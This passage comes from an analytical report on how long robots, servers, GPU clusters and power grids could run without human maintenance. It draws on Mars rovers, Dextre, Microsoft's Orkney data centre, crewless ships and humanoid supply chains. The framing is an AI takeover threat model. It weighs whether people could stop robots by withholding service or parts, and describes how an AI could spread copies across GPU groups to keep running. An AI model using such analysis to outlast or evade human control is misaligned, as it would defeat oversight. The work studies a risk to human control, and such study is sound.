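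A convincing demonstration would also have to continue beyond the first copy. A robot could use its original tools, a carefully adjusted printer and a stock of chips to make a copy that walks well. The copy would then have to make its own tools and another robot to show that nothing essential had come from the original supplies.

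## How long machines last when nobody services them

Robots would keep running for a while after people stopped servicing them, and anyone hoping to stop them that way would need to know how long. A few machines have already worked where no mechanic could easily reach them, on Mars, in orbit, on the sea floor and in the open ocean. Their operators' records show how long the machines lasted, though most were used less heavily than a working robot would be.

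### Two rovers on Mars

NASA designed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity to work for 90 days each. They landed on Mars in January 2004, and nobody has touched them since. Spirit lasted about six years before it "succumbed to a stuck wheel", according to Science News' *After 15 years on Mars, it's the end of the road*. Opportunity went silent on 10 June 2018, its 5,111th Martian day, after working for 14.4 years, or nearly 57 times its planned life.

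A dust storm ended the Opportunity rover's run on Mars. The storm covered the planet for around three months, and the rover could no longer charge its solar-powered batteries, according to Eos' *The Opportunity rover on Mars*. NASA sent more than a thousand commands to restore contact, then gave up in February 2019. A mechanic might have been able to revive the rover, but there was none on Mars.

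Nobody physically serviced the rovers, but engineers on Earth planned their work throughout. The rovers also moved very little. Opportunity drove 45.16 km in its whole life, an average of just under 9 metres per Martian day. The two rovers shared a design, but one lasted more than twice as long as the other, so one machine's long life is a poor guide to how long the next will last.

### Dextre and the arm it maintains

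Dextre, the space station's two-armed robot, has one of the longest records of any robot mechanic. It first replaced a failed part of the station, a circuit-breaker box, in August 2011. Only spacewalking astronauts had done that job before. SpaceRef's *Dextre, Space Electrician* reports that flight controllers in Houston operated the robot.

The 2014 "self-repair" mentioned earlier was partly a matter of moving a faulty camera. The camera, near the elbow of the station's large robotic arm, Canadarm2, was producing hazy pictures. The Canadian Space Agency's *Robot, heal thyself* (2014) explains that Dextre would move the camera to a less important place on the arm's mobile base, then fit a new one at the elbow. The crew had to leave the new camera in an airlock for Dextre to collect. Universe Today noted that the cameras also had custom handles for Dextre's grippers.

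In June 2024, Dextre did something closer to repairing itself. *Canada and the International Space Station Program* (Marceau, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dextre took a camera off its own body, a broken one off the mobile base and a new one from the airlock. It installed the new camera on itself and its old one on the base, and put the broken one in the airlock so that engineers on Earth could refurbish it.

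People on the ground steer nearly all of this work. Marceau and colleagues count about 360,000 commands sent to the station's Canadian robots over five years, or roughly 200 a day. People also design, build and test the spares on Earth, and rockets deliver them. In the terms used earlier, Dextre's repairs are teleoperated, and its closure for spare parts is zero.

It can't do every repair either. On 27 May 2026, one of Canadarm2's wrist joints drew too much current and didn't move as expected. The arm's segments can be removed in space, and the Canadian Space Agency had shipped key spares well in advance, according to its *Joint issue on Canadarm2* (2026). The station's partners still decided that astronauts would have to replace the joint. Two astronauts did so on 30 June in a spacewalk of 7 hours and 20 minutes (NASA, *Astronauts Repair Canadarm2 Robotic Arm and Complete Spacewalk*). The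 arm then returned to normal duties (Canadian Space Agency, update to *Planned spacewalk to replace a joint on Canadarm2*, 2026).

Dextre often works from the end of Canadarm2, so a fault in the arm can limit Dextre's ability to repair it. A fleet of repair robots would need to avoid this dependence, for example by having several robots that can each reach the others.

Canadarm2 has been in space since 2001, well beyond its 15-year design life, but it has had far more maintenance than the rovers. Spacewalkers lubricated the mechanisms in its "hands" in 2015. The wear returned, and in 2017 they swapped one hand for a less-used one from the mobile base, a mild form of cannibalisation. They have also replaced the other hand and, earlier, a wrist joint, according to Space.com's *‘Just in time for Canada Day’*.

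Robots have done less for ordinary satellites, most of which have no handles or removable parts for a robot to use. On the station, Dextre has practised unscrewing caps, cutting protective blankets and opening valves on test equipment. In 2020 it guided a hose into a port with one arm while the other held a snake-like camera to check the fit. Ground controllers ran these tests too. In 2014 the Canadian Space Agency expected robots to "one day" repair, refuel and reposition satellites in orbit. Repositioning has since become a commercial service. In 2020 a Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with an Intelsat communications satellite that was running low on fuel and took over its steering. This kept the satellite in service without replacing any of its parts.

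### A data centre on the sea floor

For an AI system that runs in a data centre, the servers matter as much as the robots. In June 2018, Microsoft sank a steel cylinder full of servers in 36 metres of water off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for 25 months and eight days. It kept a smaller group of servers in an ordinary data centre for comparison. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives the results:

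| | Servers | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea floor | 855 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Land | 135 | 8 | 5.9% |

(Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives 864 servers in the cylinder, which hardly changes the result.)

The failure rate on land was about eight times the rate under water. If both groups had been equally reliable, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 trials. But with only 14 failures in total, the true rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 times the rate under water.

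The project team thought the difference had two main causes. The cylinder contained dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and no people were inside to bump into components. Technicians who replace broken parts also seem to break some, so a well-sealed machine may last longer if they stay away.

Nothing aboard repaired the servers. Microsoft says that in a data centre of this kind, the few servers that fail early go offline, and the operator replaces all the servers about every five years. The test showed that servers can run for two years without service. It was too short to show how they would eventually fail, because it ended before fans, disks and power supplies reached the age at which they wear out. Extrapolating from the test's failure rate therefore gives an unrealistic result, with half the servers still working after some 200 years.

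The cylinder also depended on people on shore, who maintained the cable, substations and wind turbines that supplied its electricity from the Orkney grid. Microsoft has since ended the project, although Noelle Walsh, who heads its cloud operations, told DCD that "it worked".

### A ship that can lose some of its machinery

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a similar approach with a ship. Its 55-metre *Defiant* has no cabins, galley or passageways, because nobody is supposed to be aboard at sea. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) describes a design for "graceful degradation", in which equipment may fail one piece at a time but enough should still work after a year at sea for the ship to make at least 15 knots. Yacht yards would then do the repairs.

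Redundancy buys time, but less and less of it. Suppose a ship needs two working generators, and each generator has a mean life of one year and a constant failure rate. (The numbers are invented.) If all the generators run all the time, the ship lasts this long on average:

| Generators aboard | Average time until fewer than two work |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 4 | 13 months |
| 8 | 21 months |

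Each doubling of the machinery adds only seven or eight months. A ship with four generators and a crew to fix them as they failed would keep running much longer than a crewless ship with eight, as long as the crew had parts.

*Defiant* has not come close to spending a year at sea. In September 2025 it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California in five days, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. It practised refuelling at sea with nobody aboard, although the refuelling vessel had people on it and the hose carried water instead of fuel. After another 1,000 nautical miles it went into port at Long Beach, where engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability. It was still in acceptance trials in March 2026.

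In a November 2026 press release, reprinted in Seapower as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), Arc Boats announced that it would supply the ship with a new power system. The company calls the system "self-healing" because it monitors itself and can recover from faults without a technician. With no crew or repair robot aboard, that presumably means isolating a failed component and working around it. This counts as fault tolerance on the ladder of abilities at the start. According to the press release, the ship's endurance is up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's original goal.

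The T38 Devil Ray, a smaller crewless boat, has a longer documented run than *Defiant*'s five-day voyage. It completed 192 hours off California without intervention or an escort, according to its maker, MARTAC, in Navy Leaders' *MARTAC Hails Success Of Eight-Day Devil Ray USV Mission* (2026). Eight days is still short of the months designers have in mind. The sea is harsher than a nitrogen-filled cylinder, and a ship's engines, pumps and propellers wear as they turn.

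### How long GPUs keep working

The servers off Orkney drew less power than those that run today's largest AI models, so they produced less heat, which generally means fewer failures. The whole cylinder drew 240 kilowatts, or less than 300 watts per server, while a single high-end GPU can draw 700 watts.

Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 language models that training on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused nearly 59% of these stops.

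Such a cluster would last longer than three hours without people. In this kind of training, all the GPUs work in step, so one fault stops the whole job until software or a technician removes the faulty machine, but the other 16,383 GPUs still work. Even on the pessimistic assumption that every GPU fault in Meta's run had destroyed a GPU for good, the cluster would have lost about 10% of its GPUs a year. If that rate had stayed constant, about 60% would still have worked after five years.

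An AI system that only had to keep running, rather than train a successor, could spread copies of itself over many small groups of GPUs and lose the copies gradually. Cloud operators usually switch off a server with a failed part until a technician fixes it. Software that keeps the server running without that part could cut repairs by half or more, at least in simulation.

Estimates of how long an individual GPU lasts are much weaker. AI Impacts gives about five to seven years, in an essay about whether an AI could kill everyone and still keep itself running. People in online forums have suggested decades, if the chips stay cool and free of dust. The estimates may differ partly because they define "lifetime" differently. Data-centre operators often retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity, and an AI with no supply of new chips wouldn't have that choice.

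The equipment that supports the chips may fail before the chips do. Thousands of GPUs can share a cooling loop, a network switch or a power feed. If a pump failed and no backup took over, a whole hall of working chips could shut down within minutes.

### How long the power would stay on

There is nothing like the Orkney experiment for power stations, because an operator is unlikely to leave a coal plant unattended to see how long it runs. What follows is mostly inferred from how the plants work.

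Coal plants would probably stop first, within hours or days, because someone has to keep bringing in coal and removing ash. A gas plant gets its fuel by pipeline and could run as long as the pressure held, but some of the compressors that maintain the pressure need electricity. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for 18 months to two years, but its safety systems shut it down when a reading goes out of range or the plant loses its connection to the grid. Restarting it takes trained operators.

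Hydroelectric dams, wind turbines and solar farms could run longer than power plants that need fuel deliveries. Companies already operate many of them from distant control rooms. They would still stop eventually, as debris blocked water intakes or bearings ran out of lubricant.

The grid is likely to fail well before the most durable plants connected to it. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and automatic controls can correct only small differences. When a large plant stops, operators increase output from others to replace it. Without operators, one failure could overload the remaining plants and lines and spread into a blackout. Many solar installations also shut off automatically when the grid goes down, even in full sunshine.

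People discussing on forums whether an AI could outlive humanity have given more definite numbers. One participant, citing Reddit threads, expected the grid to collapse within days and generators to break within weeks or months. Another answered that solar cells can work for 30 years, so an AI with its own panels and batteries wouldn't need the grid. The first accepted this once it became clear that they were talking about different cases. Neither based their numbers on an engineering study.

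According to Marceau and colleagues, radiation reduced the power that the International Space Station's solar arrays could supply from 240 kilowatts in 2009 to 160 kilowatts by around 2021, when NASA began adding new arrays. That is a loss of a third in roughly 12 years. Restoring most of the lost power took six new arrays and 15 spacewalks. Panels on Earth generally age more slowly, though they collect more dirt.

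### Why the longest records are unusual

Opportunity is famous because it lasted. Any list of long-running machines leaves out most of the ones that broke early, such as spacecraft that failed on landing. The long-running machines also had advantages that ordinary robots lack. The rovers were extremely expensive and barely moved, and the Orkney servers sat in sealed nitrogen and had almost no moving parts except fans and disks.

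A factory humanoid is cheaper than a rover, works in dusty air and loads its joints thousands of times a day. Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW equal 52 days of continuous operation, and technicians could reach the robots whenever something went wrong. The 14 years a rover lasted are not good evidence that a factory humanoid would last as long. Servers have few parts that wear, so a fleet's computers might well outlast its arms and legs if the power stayed on.

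| Machine | Time without hands-on service | First limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 14.4 years | Dust storm cut off its solar power |
| Spirit | About 6 years | Stuck wheel |
| Canadarm2 | About 2 years between services in 2015 and 2017 | Worn mechanism in one hand |
| Orkney data centre | 25 months | None before Microsoft retrieved it (6 servers failed) |
| T38 Devil Ray | 8 days | None (the mission ended) |
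| *Defiant* | 5 days on its first ocean voyage | None reported (it reached port) |
| Meta's GPU cluster | Not tested (staff present) | Training stopped about every 3 hours, usually because of a GPU fault |
| Power grid | Not tested | Probably the balance of supply and demand |

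## Who repairs robots, factories and data centres today

Few machines have to run for years without service, because people are usually nearby to fix them. Robots have begun to do small parts of this maintenance, such as changing their own batteries. Records of this are incomplete, and most come from companies that sell the robots.

### An ambulance with human mechanics

In September 2026, GMO announced a repair van for humanoid robots that carries diagnostic equipment, tools, spare parts and a replacement robot. Engineers travel with the van and try to fix a broken humanoid on site. If they can't, the replacement takes over and they drive the broken robot to GMO's laboratory in Tokyo, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Japánban kifejlesztettek egy mentőautót, ami emberek megmentése helyett robotokat javít meg*.

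People who work on humanoid robots probably do the repairs, although some reports give the impression that a robot does. Darth Sahara's *В Японии появилась первая «скорая помощь» для человекоподобных роботов* (2026) says, in Russian, that an "engineer-humanoid" goes to the site, and a caption in Ghoshal's article mentions "a humanoid robot engineer". Euronews' *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (2026), however, lists engineers and replacement humanoids separately.

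The service is also very small. GMO has one van, sends it only to humanoids it has installed, and decides case by case whether to send it. The company resells other companies' robots, and in June it announced that it had become an authorised distributor for the Chinese manufacturer Unitree (GMO AI & Robotics, 2026). It is testing Unitree humanoids as baggage handlers at Tokyo's Haneda airport in a trial that runs until 2028.

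GMO got the idea at a robot sports event in China in August 2026, when its robot fell in a 400-metre heat and damaged its head. Engineers fitted spare parts within ten minutes so that it could run in the semi-final. 凤凰网's *机器人坏了也能叫救护车了* (2026), a Chinese report, describes the incident and cites an estimate by GMO engineer Shota Takizawa that a humanoid has a 30–40% chance of having a damaged part after three months of use. Nearly all the robots broke down in GMO's tests of strenuous movements.

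If that risk stayed constant, a humanoid would go six to eight months on average before its first damaged part, and 13–24% of a fleet would get through a year undamaged. A fleet of 100 would need about three or four repairs a week. But the estimate comes from one engineer at a company that sells maintenance, who didn't say how many hours a day the robots worked or how often the damage stopped them.

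The number of engineers needed is even less clear. GMO's laboratory will eventually have 100 humanoids and 100 engineers, according to Nation Thailand's *GMO opens Tokyo humanoid robot lab to drive physical AI adoption* (2026). But it is a research laboratory, so much of the engineers' work will be development rather than repair.

### Hours worked and failures left out

Figure's trial at BMW is one of the better-documented humanoid deployments. In each cycle, the robot had to take three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a fixture for welding. Figure set targets for speed and accuracy, and also aimed for nobody to have to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

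Figure's own account gives a cycle time of 84 seconds and placement accuracy above 99% as goals. Assembly Magazine pointed out that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met its targets. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* nevertheless presents both numbers as results.

The company also does not say how many robots shared the 1,250 hours or how many failures it counted as "minimal". At 10 hours a day, five days a week, the total is 25 weeks of work, which would be a much better record for one robot than for several taking turns. Staff could also have serviced the robots during the other 14 hours of each working day and at weekends.

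Figure later livestreamed a test of its next humanoid model, Figure 03. The robots sorted packages on a conveyor for 24 hours, and the company's founder, Brett Adcock, reported "zero failures", according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The run reached 200 hours and nearly 250,000 packages. Live in the Future's *Figure AI’s Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* reports that the three robots had no hardware failures.

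"Zero failures" may mean only that the sorting never stopped. Adcock said a robot that gets stuck resets itself, and one with a hardware or software problem can leave for maintenance while another takes its place (Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*). This makes the fleet more reliable but doesn't repair the robot that left. An investor also said the conveyor looped the same packages round, so nobody had to keep supplying new ones.

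Only one robot seems to have sorted at a time, for a combined 200 hours of work rather than the 600 that "three robots for 200 hours" suggests. The total works out at one package every 2.9 seconds, and Live in the Future gives almost the same speed, 2.83 seconds, for a single robot. Even with no hardware failures in 200 hours, the true average time between failures could be as short as 67 hours, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

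Other companies report more hours or higher success rates. The American company Agility Robotics says its humanoid Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites (Humanoid.guide). The G2, a robot from the Chinese company AGIBOT, worked for 140 hours without a break on an electronics line, with a reported success rate of 99.9% (IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*). These figures don't show how much repair the robots needed.

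A success rate gives some idea of how often someone has to step in. In an example from Live in the Future, a line runs at one task a minute and a person needs two minutes to correct each failure, so the amount of help needed depends heavily on the success rate.

| Tasks that succeed | Human help per hour of robot work |
|---|---|
| 90.2% | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute 12 seconds |
| 99.9% | 7 seconds |

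Live in the Future attributes the first rate to Xiaomi, another Chinese company. Robots could take over the corrections, but they might be slow. UBTECH's Walker S2 is 30–50% as productive as a person on selected tasks, according to Financial Times figures in Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026). At that pace, the 12 minutes would become 24–39 minutes of robot time for every hour worked.

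All these results come from runs that companies chose to publicise. Companies have little reason to announce a trial they abandoned after a week because the robots' wrists kept breaking, so typical robots probably need more help than the published records suggest.

### Hands that wear out in weeks

A robot mechanic would need durable hands. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) compares a workload of 8,000–10,000 grasps a day with a rated hand life of 300,000–500,000 cycles. At that pace, a hand would reach its rated limit in one to two months, so each arm would need six to twelve new hands a year. Some hands fail much sooner, after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg load.

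The parts of a robot hand can wear out at very different rates. ORCA is an open-source hand whose motors pull on artificial tendons. Pei reports that it completed 10,000 cycles in a row without failure, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the silicone skin deteriorated on two of its fingertips and sensor wires snapped in three. The 10,000-cycle result therefore seems to apply to the joints and tendons but not to the sense of touch.

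| Hand or part | Cycles | Time at 10,000 grasps a day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ratings | 300,000–500,000 | 30–50 days |
| Aero Hand Open, tendons | More than 400,000 | More than 40 days |
| ORCA, joints and tendons | At least 10,000 | At least 1 day |
| ORCA, sensor wires that broke | 4,500–7,000 | 11–17 hours |
| ORCA, fingertip skin that wore out | 2,000–4,000 | 5–10 hours |

The result for Aero Hand Open, another open-source hand, comes from opening and closing it for about 90 hours, a less demanding test than gripping heavy objects. According to *Aero Hand Open* (2026), owners can print replacements for damaged structural parts. They would still have to buy the seven motors, which cost $208.81, about two-thirds of the cost of materials.

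People also adjust and change these hands. They have to tighten ORCA's tendons after long use. Technicians switch the tools at the ends of Digit's arms, which the robot can't yet do itself, according to Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*. The ALOHA arms described earlier could fit a new finger to another robot, but only in a laboratory.

Agility's Pras Velagapudi told Instrumental that customers care more about durability and lifting capacity than human-like dexterity, and that simple grippers have worked best so far. Such grippers make sense for moving boxes, but they may leave the robots spreading through warehouses with hands poorly suited to unplugging a small connector or starting a screw.

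### Changing their own batteries

Changing their own batteries is the one upkeep task that companies have widely shown robots doing without help. The Walker S2 and Atlas can both do it. Robotics 24/7's *UBTECH Robotics’ Walker S2 humanoid robot offers autonomous battery swap capabilities* describes a video in which a Walker S2 in a Shenzhen warehouse walks to a charging station and swaps its battery.

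Shenzhen Government Online reports that UBTECH began mass-producing the Walker S2 in November 2025, took 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million) of humanoid orders that year, and expected to be able to make more than 10,000 industrial humanoids in 2026. UBTECH's earlier target for 2026 was 5,000, according to AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. By comparison, Techstrong puts worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at 13,318.

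It is much harder to tell how often the robots change their batteries at customers' sites, because the sales figures cover orders and production capacity, not completed swaps. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have been limited to pilots and concept tests. Airbus, which agreed to buy Walker S2s for aircraft assembly, said its project was in an "early concept testing phase".

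The Uncanny Squad, a newsletter, cites about two hours of walking or four hours of standing per battery, so a robot working around the clock would need 6–12 battery swaps a day. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 6,000–12,000. The newsletter also notes that the system's long-term reliability remains unproven. If 99.9% of swaps worked, 6–12 would still fail each day, and a person or another robot would have to rescue each affected robot before its backup battery ran out.

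Experience with cars suggests these problems can be solved. Automated stations run by the Chinese carmaker NIO have swapped tens of millions of car batteries. NIO designed the cars and stations together, so the positions of the bolts and connectors are known in advance.

Battery swapping also leaves people to install and maintain the charging station, supply it with electricity and replace batteries that no longer hold enough charge. Robots could eventually do some of this work, but repairing the station is more complicated than swapping a battery.

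### Robots that make robots

FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots, has used its own robots to build robots for more than two decades. In 2003 the magazine Business 2.0 reported that they were making about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days.

That is strong evidence that robots can do repetitive assembly in a factory designed for them. It also shows that well-maintained machines can run for weeks. But the factory would need materials for 1,500 robots, in stock or on the way, and people would have to restock it, service the tools and clear faults the machines couldn't handle. FANUC employs about 10,000 people worldwide, although many work in research, sales and customer service.

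FANUC has also automated part of maintenance. Its "Zero Down Time" software monitors robots in customers' factories and warns of wear before a part fails. A technician still has to replace the part, but can do so during a planned stop, which reduces surprise breakdowns.

Humanoid manufacturers would like to use their own robots in this way. When Agility announced its Oregon factory in 2023, it planned to have its Digit robots carry containers there. It also expected to employ more than 500 people and eventually make up to 10,000 robots a year. At those numbers, the factory would make up to about 20 robots per employee per year, not counting the people who make the parts.

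Figure said in 2025 that its humanoids would help build more humanoids at its BotQ factory. In a later account, *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, the company says BotQ has delivered more than 350 robots and gone from making one a day to one an hour. The factory has more than 150 workstations and relies on hundreds of suppliers. Figure doesn't say how many people work there, and it doesn't mention any humanoid doing assembly.

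Before leaving the factory, the robots help test themselves by squatting, jogging and doing shoulder presses thousands of times to expose weak parts. More than 80% of finished robots pass the final tests at the first attempt, so up to one in five needs more work. At a rate of one robot an hour, the factory could have nearly five to fix for every 24 hours of production.

Figure has also automated some diagnosis. It says its software can trace the cause of a fault in minutes and let a robot with a minor fault keep working at reduced performance. The company is expanding its repair service to cover customers' factories and homes, and it recalls robots when parts need changing. Maintenance work has so far grown with the fleet, even though the software makes each repair easier.

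A factory can have high output per worker and still be unable to run without people. Suppose robots complete 999 of every 1,000 steps and a person does the remaining one, such as freeing a jammed screw feeder. The factory looks almost fully automatic, but without staff it would stop at the first step that no robot can do. Its output per worker might double without increasing how long it could run unattended.

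### Servers that send for a technician

In data centres, software has taken over more of the upkeep than robots have. Facebook, now Meta, reported in 2011 that its automatic repair system did the work of about 200 system administrators, while two engineers maintained it. The software could restart a server, fix many software faults and take a bad machine out of service. When a part physically failed, it called for a technician.

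This allowed a small staff to look after many machines. In 2013 Facebook said each member of its data-centre operations staff could manage at least 20,000 servers. That ratio is probably too high for AI data centres, because GPUs fail often, as Meta's training run showed. It also leaves out many of the electricians, cooling engineers and security guards who keep the building running.

Robots have worked inside data centres for a long time, mostly in tape libraries, where a robotic arm routinely takes a cartridge of magnetic tape from a shelf and loads it into a drive to retrieve data. The arm doesn't repair anything, and a technician fixes it if it breaks.

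Other robots inspect the building. Novva, an American data-centre company, has used Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot to patrol its site in Utah and check equipment. A patrol can find a hot cable or a leaking pipe earlier than a person would, but someone still has to repair it.

A few projects have gone further. In the early 2020s, the Chinese company Alibaba introduced a wheeled robot that could replace failed hard drives, only one of the many jobs a technician does. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described prototypes for handling and cleaning the optical connections between servers. Dirt on these connections can interrupt the network, and cleaning them can restore service without replacing a part.

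Hard drives are a good first repair to automate because many slide out of the front of a server. A robot can pull out the old drive and push in a new one, much like the module swaps described earlier. It needs spare drives and software that identifies the failed drive, but it doesn't need to know how to take a machine apart.

Replacing a GPU is harder. An eight-GPU server can weigh more than 100 kg, and some have hoses for liquid cooling as well as power and network cables. Data-centre companies could make this easier by designing servers with lighter trays and connectors that robots can grip. The pumps, chillers and transformers would be harder to redesign, and people use cranes to replace the largest ones.

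## Parts and materials that robots cannot yet supply to themselves

A robot that could replace a GPU or a wrist motor would still need a new one to install. Specialist factories make nearly all of these parts, and only a few companies make some of them.

### What goes into a humanoid

The parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The consultancy advises parts makers, so it has an interest in describing a large market, but its cost breakdown is detailed. The table combines that breakdown with the national shares of production capacity in McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*.

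| Component | Share of parts cost | Main sources | Cruder substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and their magnets | 40–60%, with gears, screws and bearings | Magnets: China 90% | Heavier motors with weak magnets or none |
| Precision gears and screws | Included above | Japan, Germany and increasingly China | Simple gears with a bigger motor |
| Bearings | Included above | China 40%, Japan 25%, Germany 20% | Lower-grade bearings, changed more often |
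| Sensors | 10–20% | Joint sensors: China 40%, Japan 30%, Germany 15% | Estimating force from motor current |
| Computer and control electronics | 10–15% | Mostly Nvidia for the AI computer | Older chips, or a link to a data centre |
| Battery | 5–10% | A few large Asian companies | A heavier battery or a power cable |
| Frame | 5–10% | Many metal and plastics firms | Printed or roughly cut parts |

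**Motors.** Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in the latest version of its hands. Ordinary motors are easy to buy because electric cars use similar ones, but strong, light motors need rare-earth magnets. *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing* (Nandi, 2026), which summarises a commentary in *Chem Circularity*, reports that an Optimus contains up to 3.5 kg of these magnets.

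Magnets can keep their strength for decades unless they get too hot, and a motor usually burns out because its insulation fails. A robot mechanic might therefore reuse the magnets from a failed motor. A fleet needs far fewer new magnets to maintain itself than to grow.

Robots could also do without rare earths. Ferrite magnets, which are mostly iron oxide, store roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same volume, and some industrial motors have no permanent magnets. These motors are heavier, which hardly matters in a machine bolted to the floor but does in a humanoid, which has to lift its elbow motors whenever it raises an arm.

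**Gears and screws.** Many robot arms use strain-wave gears, in which a thin, flexible toothed ring greatly reduces speed with almost no play. McKinsey expects a bottleneck in these gears because they require very precise machining and new production lines take a long time to qualify. Humanoid.guide (2026), in a preview of a market report that it sells, reports that Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese company, has half of the market. Linear joints need precision screws, and MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of one special type of ball screw.

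Legs can use a simpler design. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) reports that MIT's Cheetah robots combined a large motor with a single set of ordinary planetary gears, at a ratio as low as 5.8 to 1. A joint's resistance to being pushed back grows with the square of its gear ratio. With the same motor, a joint geared at 100 to 1 would therefore resist about 300 times as strongly, which is bad for a leg that hits the ground at every step. But low gearing multiplies the motor's force less, so the motor has to be stronger. A stronger motor usually needs more magnets, which are scarce too.

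**Bearings.** Engineers estimate the life of a ball bearing with a standard formula:

life = (C ÷ P)³ million turns

Here P is the load on the bearing and C is its load rating. About 90% of bearings should last at least this long. If a crude workshop could make only bearings with half the usual rating, they would last an eighth as long. That might be acceptable if robots could change bearings with little work, but extra maintenance can quickly use up a fleet's working hours, as the earlier repair-time example showed.

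**Sensors.** Only a few companies make the sensors that measure force and twist in a robot's wrist, and each sensor needs careful calibration. Some robots could manage without them, because in a joint with low gearing the current that the motor draws roughly indicates how hard the joint is pushing. It is unclear how far this method could replace the sensors. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (Bethel, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has systematically measured how much gear play, uneven torque or sensor wear a robot's software can compensate for before the robot's work suffers, and that engineers could measure this on existing robots.

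**Batteries** wear out faster than most other parts. A Walker S2 working around the clock would use up one or two a year if it swapped batteries 6–12 times a day, as estimated earlier, and each battery lasted 2,000 charges. A robot in a factory could run from a cable instead.

Parts shortages already delay work even for people on good terms with their suppliers. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation based on work with humanoids from four companies, calls hardware reliability and availability "persistent bottlenecks" and lists a dependable supply of spare parts among researchers' needs.

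### When China restricted magnets

In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat. Within weeks, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the "magnet issue" had affected production of the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025). Fortune reported that Tesla might wait six months or more for a licence, and quoted Musk saying production would move "as fast as the slowest and least lucky component in the entire thing".

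China announced much broader rare earth controls in October 2025, then paused them for a year after a summit with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licences are still in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use, but it still bans sales for military use (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

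The controls have not produced a worldwide shortage. China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but the government restricted the flow to the United States and, from January, to Japan, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*. Customs data for August 2026 show the difference by destination:

| Destination | Magnets shipped in August 2026 | Change from August 2025 |
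|---|---|---|
| United States | 512 tonnes | −13% |
| Japan | 212 tonnes | −17% |

The American figures come from MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) and the Japanese ones from China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Shipments to Japan fell by 52% in July.

Robot makers need very few of these magnets so far. MERICS estimates that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, so the world made roughly 14,000. At 3.5 kg of magnets each, they would have needed about 50 tonnes, a tenth of what the United States imported from China in that month. A company like Tesla can therefore run short because it lacks a licence, even when plenty of magnets are being shipped.

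That would change if production grew. Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* estimates that making 1.4 million humanoids a year would take 1.7% of the existing supply of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, and that making 10 million would take about 12%.

The United States has also imposed restrictions. In July 2026 its communications regulator stopped authorising new models of foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) forecast that China would make nearly 70% of the world's humanoids that year. Bethel and colleagues warn that the United States still depends on foreign suppliers despite the rule, because robots assembled there use foreign parts and no American factory winds the motors for humanoids.

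The magnet controls let a single government delay a rich company's robots within weeks, which is some encouraging evidence that people could stop robots by withholding parts. But the controls only slowed the production of new robots and did not stop the ones already working.

### The memory shortage

In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and expensive. Nvidia warned that servers containing its AI chips would cost over 15% more (Morganbesser, 2026, *Nvidia says it’s raising some prices more than 15%*).

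Robot makers faced steeper price increases. Many humanoids use Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer that runs AI models on board. In July, Nvidia raised the price of the developer kit for the most powerful Jetson from $3,499 to $5,499, and that of one older module from $99 to $199, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *预算又不够了！英伟达上调Jetson全线价格* (2026). Nvidia's American website listed all three developer kits as out of stock. The company gave no reason for the increases, but analysts blamed the cost of memory.

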